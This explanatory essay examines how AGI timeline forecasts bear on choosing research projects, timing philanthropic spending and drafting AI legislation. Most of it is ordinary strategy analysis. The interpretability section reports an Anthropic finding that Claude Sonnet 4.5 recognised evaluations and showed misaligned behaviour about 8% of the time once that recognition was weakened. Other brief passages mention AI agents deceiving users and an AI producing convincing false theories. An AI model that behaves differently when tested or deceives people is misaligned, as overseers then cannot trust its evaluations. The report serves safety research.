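How a timeline forecast affects the case for a research project depends on the project's lead time, including the time others need to adopt the results. It also depends on whether extra people could finish the project sooner, whether the results apply only to today's AI designs, and whether AI could soon do the work much faster. Most of the debate has been about alignment research, because its results have to be ready before very capable AI arrives.

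### Work that extra people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a toy model in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those person-years in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years fall into four pieces that each take one person 25 consecutive years, and adding more people wouldn't finish any of them sooner.

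A project takes at least the larger of S and W ÷ N, where S is the length of its longest sequential piece, W is the amount of parallel work and N is the number of people doing that parallel work. If S is 25 years and W is 900 person-years, 36 people would finish the parallel work in 900 ÷ 36 = 25 years, and hiring more people would not shorten the project.

Alignment work that needs 25 years of sequential research would finish with a year to spare if AGI is 26 years away. If AGI comes two years sooner, the work would be a year short, even if all 900 person-years of parallel research were complete. Soares was answering researchers who admit that their work speeds up AI but say that it advances alignment more. He thinks they are usually giving up sequential time, which is scarcer, to get parallel work done.

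Soares expects theory to be the most sequential part, because a field may have to replace its basic concepts several times, and in mathematics and physics this has sometimes taken a new generation of researchers. Studying how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide among many people. One commenter objected that the distinction matters less when nobody knows which problems are worth working on, since parallel work may reveal them.

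The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long the sequential part of alignment research will take. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that 10–20% of the work is done, after comparing the person-years involved with those for steam engines and the Apollo programme. But a total in person-years doesn't show how much of the work has to be done in order.

The model also leaves out help from AI. Suppose AGI is D years away and AI multiplies the speed of the sequential work by k during the last m of those years. The work is ready in time if

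(D − m) + k × m ≥ 25

If D is 24, AI only has to double the speed of the work for the final year (23 + 2 = 25), so losing two years no longer means the project finishes too late. If D is 5, AI has to make the work 11 times as fast for the last two years, or 21 times as fast for the last year alone. METR's November estimate for AI development at Anthropic was a speed-up of about 2 times.

Many forecasts of AGI already assume that AI will speed up AI development, so a planner who compares a research project's length with such a forecast should also allow for AI speeding up the project. If AI doubled the speed of both from today, AGI would arrive in 13 years instead of 26, and the project's sequential work would take 12.5 years instead of 25, still just in time. If AI development became four times as fast and the project's theoretical work only twice as fast, AGI would arrive in 6.5 years, six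 years before the theory was ready.

In early 2025, AI was improving faster at writing code than at coming up with ideas, which pointed to the second case. Since then it has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so it now seems to be speeding up theory too. But solving a problem already stated is different from finding the concepts a new field needs.

Some research is slow because the data take years to collect. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives the example of ageing research, which needs measurements of the same people over many years. AI may analyse the data in an afternoon, but it can't recover measurements that nobody took. Someone who expects AI to take over such a field soon should start the measurements now and leave the analysis for later.

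### Work that is cheaper to do later

Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, argues for waiting in *You should delay engineering heavy research* (2025). He compares research to space travel, where a probe launched to Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040 with better engines. His rule of thumb is to assume that the coding time for a project halves every year. He says that before starting anything large, researchers should explain why they need to do it this year instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

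Unlike a probe, a research team can switch to better tools halfway through, so waiting saves labour but doesn't make the results arrive sooner. Suppose a project needs 12 months of coding at today's speed. A team that starts now finishes in a year at most, while a team that waits two years needs only three months and finishes in month 27. If there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives between those dates and makes the results useless, waiting reduces the project's expected value by 40% but its labour by 75%. For the team that waits, each month of coding produces 0.6 ÷ 3 = 20% of the project's value, compared with 1 ÷ 12 = about 8% for the team that starts now. Waiting is better if the team has other good work to do in the meantime, but the team should start now if this project is far more important than anything else it could do.

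Paleka concluded that half the papers he had contributed to in 2024 were mistimed, although conferences had accepted or would probably accept all of them. One studied attacks on AI models that were soon out of date, and he thought a team could do the same study much more efficiently in 2026, with more relevant results. He also noted that doing the work had made him a stronger researcher, which waiting would not have done.

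He makes an exception for work meant to influence policy or start a new research agenda, because ideas take time to spread. A commenter liked the idea of saving effort for a final sprint but worried that people might misjudge when the end was near and start too late.

### Wentworth's claim that dates mostly do not matter

Wentworth (2022) argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that researchers rarely need to know when AGI will arrive. He estimated that building, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given time would take about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether it is 10 years away or 100. He put the threshold for training new researchers at about five years.

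Paleka replied that the date is closely tied to whether the first dangerous AI will resemble today's. Methods for studying the inner workings of transformers, the design behind current language models, might fail completely on another design. Wentworth agreed that the design mattered, but thought people should forecast it directly instead of the date. Adam Jermyn, another commenter, pointed out that the date is evidence about the design. For example, if the world lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take longer, and researchers would have more time to invent a different kind of AI first.

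Other commenters questioned whether all long-term research belongs in one category. A three-year project and a 20-year project both take longer than 18 months, but only the first can finish if AGI arrives in five years. Wentworth replied that good foundational research tackles problems that block many approaches, so each advance is useful before the whole theory is complete. His own work on abstraction began as pure theory about agents and turned out to be potentially relevant to studying real models. His reply answers the objection only for research that produces useful results along the way.

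Jacob Cannell doubted that new theorists could influence AGI in time. When the Wright brothers built their aircraft, the basic principles of aerodynamics were decades old, and it was too late to influence flight through theory. Similarly, he argued, if AGI was less than ten years away, most of the early theory behind it already existed, and it was probably unwise to begin a research career that would produce nothing for five years.

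Nathan Helm-Burger accepted Wentworth's thresholds but not his conclusion. In *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* (2022), he argued that AGI might be as little as five years away, which made mentoring and highly sequential research less valuable. He wanted researchers to build a secure environment for testing dangerous models, since they would need one eventually and would lose little if it was ready early.

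Under Wentworth's thresholds, how much the AGI date matters to choosing a project now depends on which forecast you use. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028. On Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, AI may well outdo top experts by then, so the date matters a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI much later, so on its forecast the date mostly doesn't matter. The 18-month threshold may also be too long now. Wentworth told a commenter that it would fall if people could implement ideas faster, which AI coding tools now let them do.

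He has followed his own advice. In the latest update to *The Plan* (2025), he writes that if AGI is near, his group will have to delegate some work to AI, but human understanding will probably remain the bottleneck, because someone has to tell real progress from "slop". The group therefore plans to keep working on foundational questions "until very late in the game".

### Handing unfinished research to AI

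Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that long-term research can be worth doing even if advanced AI arrives soon and the project produces nothing useful by itself. At some point AI systems will start doing alignment research, and people will have to tell them what to work on. If people have already developed a research direction far enough to describe it clearly, they can ask the AI to continue it. Otherwise they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is promising. Nesov thinks this mainly favours theory that would take people decades to finish. Research with near-term uses depends less on this argument.

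Nikola Jurkovic replied that the AI systems have to pursue the research, and that the leaders of AI companies probably won't devote computing power to an agenda they don't respect. Jurkovic therefore advised an agenda's supporters to work on their credibility now. Wentworth disagreed, because several companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, and outside researchers can direct these themselves. Lucas Teixeira answered that once AI can automate research, companies may use most of their computing power internally. Outsiders would still have some AI systems doing research, but too few to keep up.

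Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepted that half-finished work is better than nothing but guessed that the early arrival of advanced AI would cut the value of long-term research by a factor of ten. He argued that if only months or a few years are left, theory takes time away from testing current models and working on policy, and that an agenda built on a mistake could mislead the AI. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do.

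Both sides need the AI to be trustworthy enough to help. A system that can finish a theory of alignment may also be able to produce a convincing false one. One reply therefore suggested concentrating on how to check whether an approach works, and on whether it could work at all. This seems the best way to use Nesov's argument. A precise problem with a test for a correct answer is much easier to hand over to an AI than 200 pages of promising ideas. Researchers can already test how well their notes would transfer by seeing whether a current model can make any progress with them.

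### Research groups that changed their plans

The clearest recent case comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-built systems are safe. In one part of the programme, ARIA had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI for this work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

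ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now expected many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default". He already thought it more likely than not that the agency would select no applicant.

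Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that ARIA moved the £18 million meant for training AI to the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity the main application. Shorter timelines were one reason, since Dalrymple thought results would come faster in information technology. Another reason, according to the plan, was that dangerous AI had become more openly available than the programme had assumed.

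ARIA's decision depended on when AI would acquire particular skills, not on a date for AGI. Paleka similarly advises putting off engineering that AI will soon make easy, but ARIA decided not to do the work at all. The agency continued some slow research. It let existing projects on physical systems run to their scheduled end, and its revised plan still includes what Ammann calls long-horizon bets on theory.

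Timelines played a smaller part at Google DeepMind. Its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had hoped to reverse-engineer them completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the team would instead work on problems where it could measure success on today's models. One example it gives of such work is from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers weakened that recognition inside the model, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time.

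The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five. But it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and it was also disappointed by the progress of the older approach. It had spent a year on one popular technique and learned little at first, because it measured how closely the technique reproduced a model's internal activity instead of whether doing so helped with any task. The forecast made the change more urgent, but the team might well have changed its approach anyway.

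A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Both can be right, because a field needs some people doing each kind of work. The Google DeepMind team says it doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, but it thinks the next researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

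MIRI, where Soares works, made an earlier and more drastic change. It said in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it had become more pessimistic that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy provided more time. A staff member later told the forum writer Roko that MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before. Its new governance team has since drafted a treaty to halt dangerous AI development (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

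A research group can move towards short-term work without citing a timeline forecast. Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* moved most of the group's research to experiments on language models, and one option was to develop AI assistants that could advance the group's own agendas, much as Nesov proposes. The plan's stated reasons are building expertise and working with AI companies, and it mentions no forecast.

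### Comparing two projects

Priya, a hypothetical researcher, is choosing her next project. She could spend a year building a monitor that catches AI agents deceiving their users, but it would work only on today's designs. Or she could develop a theory of how AI systems come to have goals, which would apply to any design but take eight years at today's pace. She thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within three years, a 25% chance that it arrives in three to ten years, and a 25% chance that it arrives later.

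She rates the monitor at 10 if AGI arrives early, 5 if it arrives in the middle period and 2 if it arrives late. The ratings fall because designs may change and other people may build something similar. The monitor's expected value is 6.75. She rates the finished theory at 20, but its expected value depends on what happens if she runs out of time. In the table, each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The last column assumes that she splits the remaining probability equally between middle and late arrival.

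| Assumption | Theory's value (early, middle, late) | Expected value | Theory is better if the chance of early arrival is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory is worthless if AGI arrives early | 0, 4, 20 | 6.0 | 46% |
| AI continues it, for a tenth of its full value | 2, 4, 20 | 7.0 | 52% |
| There is only a 50% chance that anyone asks AI to continue it | 1, 4, 20 | 6.5 | 49% |
| AI tools help Priya finish sooner in the middle period | 1, 12, 20 | 8.5 | 58% |

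The second row uses Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten. He offered it as an objection to Nesov, but it still makes the theory the better choice, because Priya isn't certain that AGI will arrive early and the theory keeps its full value if AGI arrives late. In the third row, doubt about whether anyone would take up her work reverses the choice again.

The last row makes the most difference, so before comparing more forecasts, Priya should spend a few weeks using AI tools on a small part of the theory. If the tools double her pace, she has good reason to choose the theory. If they only help her write it up, she should go back to the third row, where the projects are nearly equal, and choose the one she is better suited to. She should also check whether the monitor can wait. If AI could build it in a week next year, she could start the theory now and still have the monitor in time for most early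 arrival dates.

### Dropping every slow project at once

Cancelling every project that takes longer than a few years can be a mistake, even for a group that has moved its forecast earlier. In Soares's model, if 40 people did the research over 25 years, 36 would work on the parallel part and four on the sequential part. Moving those four to the parallel part would speed it up by 11%. If AGI then failed to arrive and the group restarted the sequential work after five years, that work would finish five years late, however many people the group hired. A group that had neglected the parallel part could catch up by hiring.

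Cancelling the slow projects would be right if the group were certain that AGI would arrive in ten years and that AI could not help finish the work. With a broad forecast, the group gives up little by keeping four people on these projects, compared with what it would lose by cancelling them if AGI came late. A very small group may not be able to spare anyone, but before stopping the work it can check whether another group is continuing it.

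The error is easiest to spot when all the cancelled projects were cancelled for the same reason, usually that there is no time. Another sign is that every surviving project ends before the same year. The group should instead ask what each slow project would lose if it were paused for two years. An engineering project may lose nothing, because AI will make it cheaper in the meantime. A series of yearly measurements would have a permanent gap, and a theory group might lose the only people who understand the problem.

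When the group stops a project, it should spend a few weeks recording the open problem, the approaches that failed and how to recognise a correct answer, so that a person or an AI system could resume the work.

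## Choosing when to spend money

A funder who wants to reduce the risks from AI can give money away now or invest it and give more later. Giving now lets work start sooner, which matters for work that takes years to produce results, such as building an organisation. If the funder waits, AGI may arrive before they spend the money.

Suppose investments grow by 8% a year, and a dollar does the same good whenever it is spent before AGI arrives, but none afterwards. After five years each dollar has become $1.47, so waiting is better if the chance that AGI has not arrived by then is above 1 ÷ 1.47, or 68%. At Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, a dollar held until then does 1.18 times as much expected good as a dollar spent now (0.8 × 1.47), so waiting is better. At the 50% chance implied by Kokotajlo's January curve, it does only 0.73 times as much (0.5 × 1.47), so waiting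 is worse. But if the money grew tenfold, waiting would be better even with an 11% chance of spending it before AGI. Much of the argument among funders in 2026 is about whether to expect such growth, and what the money could still buy by then.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated a whole spending schedule instead of a single choice between now and later. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Research includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence is control over how AGI develops, through personal contacts or policy. With their main inputs, the three stocks change each year as follows:

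change in money = r × M − x − z

change in research = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in influence = c × z^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence, and x and z are the year's spending on research and on influence. The growth rate of savings, r, starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. The exponent 0.3 in the second line makes rushing wasteful, because spending four years' research budget in one year produces only 4^0.3, or about 1.5, years' worth of research. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes. Influence has a half-life of under three years, since the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind. The influence a dollar buys, c, also falls over time as others compete for influence.

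Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, S, and a plentiful supply of one only partly makes up for a lack of the other. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance. A little extra preparedness raises the chance nearly three times as much when it is 50% as when it is 10%. The last step weights the chance of success at each date by p(t), the probability that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results:

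U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The final factor discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U. The table gives the average share of capital spent each year from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedules, though some figures differ by a few percentage points elsewhere in the post.

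| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion of capital, so spending 12% a year, the rate in the middle of the table, would come to $480 million. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, or $120 million.

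A harder problem calls for slower spending if AGI is decades away, because the funder has time to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is only a few years away, there is no time to save that much, and a harder problem calls for faster spending.

The 35% figure is the highest in the table, and it assumes that the funder knows the forecast and the difficulty. In November 2022 Cook added a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. In that version, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Those rates were a better guide for a funder who was unsure of the inputs, and they still supported the claim that funders were spending too slowly.

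### Inputs that did not last

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reported spending "at least five minutes" on each estimate, "sometimes no more". The estimate for money was the first to prove wrong. Cook and Corlouer had assumed that about 15% of the effective altruism movement's $32.3 billion would go to AI risk, but $17 billion of that $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Without his fortune, the capital for AI risk would have been about $2.3 billion, and the movement's past growth would have been about 7% a year instead of 21%. When Cook and Corlouer tested halving the starting money, U fell from 0.32 to 0.22.

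Since then, the growth of AI companies has created far larger fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to philanthropy without saying how soon it will spend the money, and many Anthropic employees plan to give away shares that they could not yet sell freely in mid-2026. When Cook and Corlouer tested their model with ten times the starting money, U rose to 0.67 and the best spending rate was much higher. But they treated all the money as belonging to one funder, and they thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor handling of research that others pay for. A funder in 2026 has to guess what thousands of new donors will do.

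The model also assigns no value to money left over after AGI arrives. The toy model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* does value leftover money, and under its best schedule a funder spends only 5% a year even when the median date for AGI is ten years away. An earlier draft of that paper ignored leftover money, and under its best schedules a funder spent a much larger share each decade. A funder therefore needs to decide what money could do after AGI before relying on either model.

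### MacAskill and Manifund

Forethought's summer 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* presents Will MacAskill's case for waiting to give. He argues that a large donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. He would give most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI improves itself and progress becomes extremely fast, rather than treat AGI as a deadline. Donors could then pay for AI workers instead of human staff, so a good organisation could expand without waiting to hire people.

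According to Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, MacAskill suggested in a draft of his argument that a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends 30–50%. A donor with $1 billion would then give $300–500 million instead of $50 million.

Manifund assumes in its first argument that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all philanthropic funding. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half the total. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI stock will have grown tenfold too. The $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from them will be $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

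The tenfold growth cancels out in this example, because everyone's money grows equally. The donor's share shrinks because so many new donors arrive. On Manifund's assumption, waiting is better if

s × v × G > F

where G is the growth in the donor's money, F is the growth in total funding for the cause, s is the chance that the money is still in time, and v is how many times more good the same share of funding does later. In Manifund's example G is 10 and F is 500, so a given share would have to do at least 50 times as much good later. But if only a twentieth of the new money goes to the donor's cause, F is 25. With a 70% chance of being in time, v then needs to be only about 3.6.

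MacAskill and his critics disagree most about how useful later money will be. He expects AI labour to make it unusually useful, and thinks donors who adapt faster than large institutions will find "crazy philanthropic bargains". Manifund replies that humans may have lost much of their influence by then, and that handing AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment comes close to letting it take over. A comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that later money will do far less good because either humanity will already have lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant.

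MacAskill has his own doubts about waiting. New donors may crowd out the saved money, a richer world may offer worse opportunities, and a donor's values may change over a long wait. One remedy he discusses for changing values is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. He also worries that the whole argument fails if donors can learn to give well on a large scale only through step-by-step real-world experience, which AI thinking could not shorten.

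Similarly, Manifund's best argument is that organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and that donors need practice and time to see how their grants turned out. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best use of money now is often to prepare to give more, and faster, at the crucial time, and he sees opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks most good grants already help with this preparation. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives examples of preparation that can't wait, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

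Part of the dispute is about values, according to another comment there. MacAskill thinks that futures where humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so he cares relatively more about steering the future than about survival. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has less reason to wait, because money that arrives after a takeover is useless. For that donor, spending 5% by the end of 2029 looks too low unless they think AGI is unlikely by then or can't find good grants. But spending 30–50% would be a poor target for a donor with no staff to assess applications. They could first fund people who can find and run good projects, then give more as those people succeed.

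MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that they don't run out of good opportunities. Someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best project they know, while someone with $1 billion has to fund many worse ones if they spend it all this year. Some opportunities also favour small gifts. US law limits what one person can give directly to a candidate's campaign to about $7,000 per election cycle, so a donor can't make up for a missed election by giving ten times as much at the next.

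### When AI shares fall

Soon after this exchange, AI shares fell sharply. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the main US index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A donor who held those shares in September and hoped for tenfold growth now needs them to grow about 13-fold to reach the same sum, which is a small change compared with the difference between tenfold and 100-fold growth.

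The fall matters more to funders who have promised grants. A foundation with $100 million in chip shares that had promised $25 million a year for three years would have had $25 million left to invest. After a 25% fall, it has just enough to pay the grants. If it had kept the $75 million for grants in cash or short-term bonds and invested only the rest in shares, it would have avoided most of the loss.

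Many donors to AI safety hold similar stocks, so their budgets shrink together when prices fall, and a charity that loses one donor can't easily turn to another. A fall in prices doesn't weaken Manifund's argument about shares of total funding, because it affects the donor who waits as well as the others.

A donor can also be right about the date of AGI and still lose money. Brooks (2026) writes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that investors worried in early November about tighter permits and regulation for data centres. In the same month, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. Even if AI succeeds, competition may pass most of the gains to customers, or governments may tax those gains heavily. A timeline forecast is therefore only part of what a donor needs to assess MacAskill's figure of 10 to 100 times.

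### What interest rates imply

The returns MacAskill describes are possible only if the market has underestimated AI, as he thinks it has. One reader of Manifund's reply seemed to doubt that such returns are easy to find, joking that anyone who can find them so easily should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. The paper considers both AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that kills everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon, and when they save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because expecting extinction would lower them, while expecting fast growth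 could raise or lower them.

Chow and colleagues' evidence includes inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. In their original forum post, they pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

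Rates have since risen. Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75% in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. That was the highest in at least 20 years but, he said, far below what it would be if markets shared San Francisco's expectations about AI. By August it was around 3%, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026).

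A rough calculation shows how much such figures can reveal. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a bond's repayment may be worth nothing to investors who are dead, or who live in such abundance that nobody lacks anything. Let p be the chance of either outcome before the bond matures in h years, and b the real yield investors would want if neither were possible. If AI has no other effect on yields, the actual yield y satisfies

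1 + y = (1 + b) × (1 − p)^(−1/h)

The table shows the p that this implies for recent US real yields.

| Yield without such AI (b) | 10-year bond yielding 2.9% | 30-year bond yielding 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 44% |
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 2.5% | 4% | 14% |

Nobody can observe b, so the 30-year bond's yield is compatible with almost any probability from small to nearly 50%. The 10-year bond is more informative. If b is 2%, a 50% chance of extinction or abundance within ten years would raise its yield to about 9.3%. Bond investors clearly don't expect that, but they could expect AI that outperforms experts in 2028 and changes the economy more slowly. Halperin himself says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether markets expect growth of 5% a year.

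### Why yields have moved

It is unclear how much of this year's rise in yields is due to AI. The bank ING estimated that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). ING attributed about 70% of that fifth to expected productivity growth and 25% to borrowing by AI companies, so expected productivity growth would account for about 14% of the whole rise. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank also thought investors might be expecting an AI productivity boom, according to *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026).

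Robertson's sources put more emphasis on borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. Brooks blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields hardly moved during the sell-off in AI shares in early November. That is fair evidence against the borrowing explanation, but the sell-off reflected a week of worry about data-centre permits, which may not have changed what investors expect from AI over 30 years. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields had also fallen during the October sell-off, when investors bought government bonds for safety.

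Andrews and Farboodi looked for a more direct link by examining US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simplest version of the interest-rate argument, news of fast progress should have raised them. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases around which the median AGI date on Metaculus moved earlier.

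Investors therefore seem to react to AI news, but the direction is hard to explain. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* found that 10-year yields fell by 0.09 percentage points over 15 days around 17 events. Investors may have lowered their estimate of economic growth or of the chance of an extreme outcome. AI may also move wealth to people who save more, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. The paper favours the last explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found the same fall for closed models, but a rise of about 0.1 percentage points for open models, which anyone can download. The combined effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

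Theorists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise or fall. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth brings new goods, such as a drug that adds decades of life, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall. In the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by contrast, households compete for wealth before AI arrives, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

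A funder can treat bond prices as one more forecast, most useful for judging whether AI will cause explosive growth or extinction within ten years. But the funder's plans for grants and investments have to assume the same timeline. If the market's forecast is right, there is probably more time to give, but no reason to expect AI shares to grow tenfold. If the forecast is wrong because such AI is near, the returns may be enormous, but there is less time to spend them.

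### Staking income and investments on one forecast

People who expect AI to succeed quickly often work in AI, and many also invest in it. Rosa, a hypothetical engineer at an AI company, earns $300,000 a year and has $1 million in savings. The table compares her position after two years if the boom continues and if it ends, assuming that in a slump she loses her job after six months.

| | Boom continues | Boom ends |
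|---|---|---|
| Pay over two years | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Savings, if all in AI shares | $2,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Savings, if one-fifth in AI shares | $1,280,000 | $860,000 |

With all her savings in AI shares, she has $2.6 million in the boom, before tax and living costs, but only $450,000 in the slump, when other AI companies are also cutting jobs. With a fifth in AI shares, she has $1.88 million in the boom and about $1 million in the slump. The smaller holding reduces her total by just over a quarter in the boom but more than doubles it in the slump. A translator whose work would disappear if AI succeeded is in the opposite position, and might sensibly hold some AI shares because they would probably rise as the translator's income fell.

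Donors have a better reason than employees to hold AI shares. If money for AI safety does the most good when AI arrives early, shares that rise in that case give donors more money when it is most useful. This reasoning applies to Rosa's charitable fund but not to the money she needs for rent. It is weaker for a charity whose donors all work at AI companies, because its donations and reserves would fall together.

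People who make this error usually justify their job, investments and promised donations with the same prediction, such as "AI will be enormous by 2029". To check, Rosa can list every source of money she relies on and estimate what each would be worth if AI shares halved and the milestone came ten years late. If every figure falls, she has made the same bet several times. She may not be allowed to sell her employer's shares yet, but she can move her other savings out of AI and avoid promising donations that depend on the share price.

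## Choosing public policy

A law takes effect only after several stages, most of which can't start until the previous one is finished. Legislators draft and pass it, officials hire staff and write detailed rules, and companies then get time to comply. To find out whether a law could be ready before an AI milestone, a government should add up the time all these stages take and compare the resulting date with a range of possible dates for the milestone.

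### From a draft to a working law

The US Congress has spent much of 2026 on the first two stages. LawAI, a legal think tank, says the Great American AI Act came out of months of negotiation between the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who released a discussion draft in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

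The SAFE AI Act is at an even earlier stage. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), dated 19 November, one sponsor explains that they were still seeking comments on the text. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of dangerous models. It would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider time the bill's biggest problem, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

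The relevant milestone for this bill is therefore the full automation of AI research. Suppose an adviser gives it a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 20% by mid-2028, 28% by the end of 2028, 33% by mid-2029, 38% by the end of 2029 and 48% by the end of 2030. The first two figures are invented, and the others follow Ryan Greenblatt's forecast, as interpreted in *Timelines to what?* The table shows the chance that automation arrives before most of the measures start.

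| President signs the Act | Measures start 18 months later | Measures start 6 months later |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | 28% | 12% |
| End of December 2027 | 33% | 20% |
| End of June 2029 | 48% | 38% |

The bill's drafters control the 18 months, but not how long Congress takes. If the president signs in June 2027, the slow version has a 72% chance of being in time and the fast version has an 88% chance. The fast version is better if rushing leaves it at least 82% as effective as the slow one (0.72 ÷ 0.88). This assumes that a late law is worthless, but it would still have some value because the draft also makes developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. If a late law keeps half its value, the fast version has to be about 91% as effective.

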